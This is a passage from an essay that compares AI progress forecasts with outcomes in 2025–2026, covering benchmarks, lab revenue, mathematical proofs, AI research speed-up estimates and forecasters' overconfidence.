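| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, on METR's tests | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
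| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI Impacts respondents: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts in the table were higher than most people's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert on the panel predicted 14% on the programming test for 2026. The mathematical forecast was the furthest out. Todd's counterexample is OpenAI's September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which are the subject of a Millennium Prize problem. The result came less than two years after the survey. In November the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed the proof of another Millennium problem, the Riemann hypothesis.

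Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He only half believed that the faster AI progress that began in 2024 would last. He also treated equal point gains on benchmarks as equally hard. The odds of solving a problem roughly double when a score rises from 2% to 4%, and again when it rises from 10% to 20%, so steady progress measured in points looks slow at first and then very fast.

The five misses may amount to little more than one mistake, because anyone who underestimated the general trend would have been too low on mathematics, programming and revenue together. A separate set of forecasts for 2025 was more accurate. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that its participants had been about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. One exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where Epoch AI's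 *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found the median forecast about 20 points too low.

How accurate a forecast looks also depends on what is measured. Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts, because events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in its scenario. Naam says, based on data from inside OpenAI and Google, that it dramatically overestimates the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. Both can be right if AI's test scores and sales have grown faster than its ability to do messy work.

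Todd's results still count heavily against people who were sceptical about how fast AI would progress, because many of their testable predictions failed. A sceptic who now says that some ability is decades away should explain why their reasoning is better than sceptics' reasoning was in 2024.

But most of the forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there have been none. Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted very fast improvement in AI have been right, which makes the absence of disruption more puzzling. It is less puzzling if AI's abilities and economic change are only loosely connected, as Narayanan and Kapoor maintain, or if wages collapse only near the end of automation, as in Korinek and Suh's model.

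The three links are about what would follow from AGI, whereas most of these forecasts are about how soon AI will reach some level. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 and, if it arrives by then, a 20% chance of full automation within the following ten years. The chance of both is 10%. If fast progress persuades this person to raise the first figure to 90%, the chance of both rises to 18%, but the link is no stronger, because the chance of full automation given AGI is still 20%.

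A FrontierMath score doesn't show whether people can follow the proofs, and nobody in Todd's comparison had forecast whether they could. Revenue shows that customers find AI worth paying for, but they may still employ as many people as before. Revenue also doesn't show whether a general model replaces a specialised program or uses it.

The forecasts that come closest to testing what AGI implies are about how much AI speeds up AI research. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team did not expect a substantial one. METR then estimated a speed-up of about two times at Anthropic, with 1.3 at the bottom of its range. Sceptics of self-improvement have more reason to take this miss seriously than any benchmark score, although a twofold speed-up is still compatible with self-improvement that levels off.

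Forecasters have also been overconfident. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked his readers for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the right answer. On one question, about how AI would rank in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them could be right. He found the same overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected AGI soon and among people who didn't.
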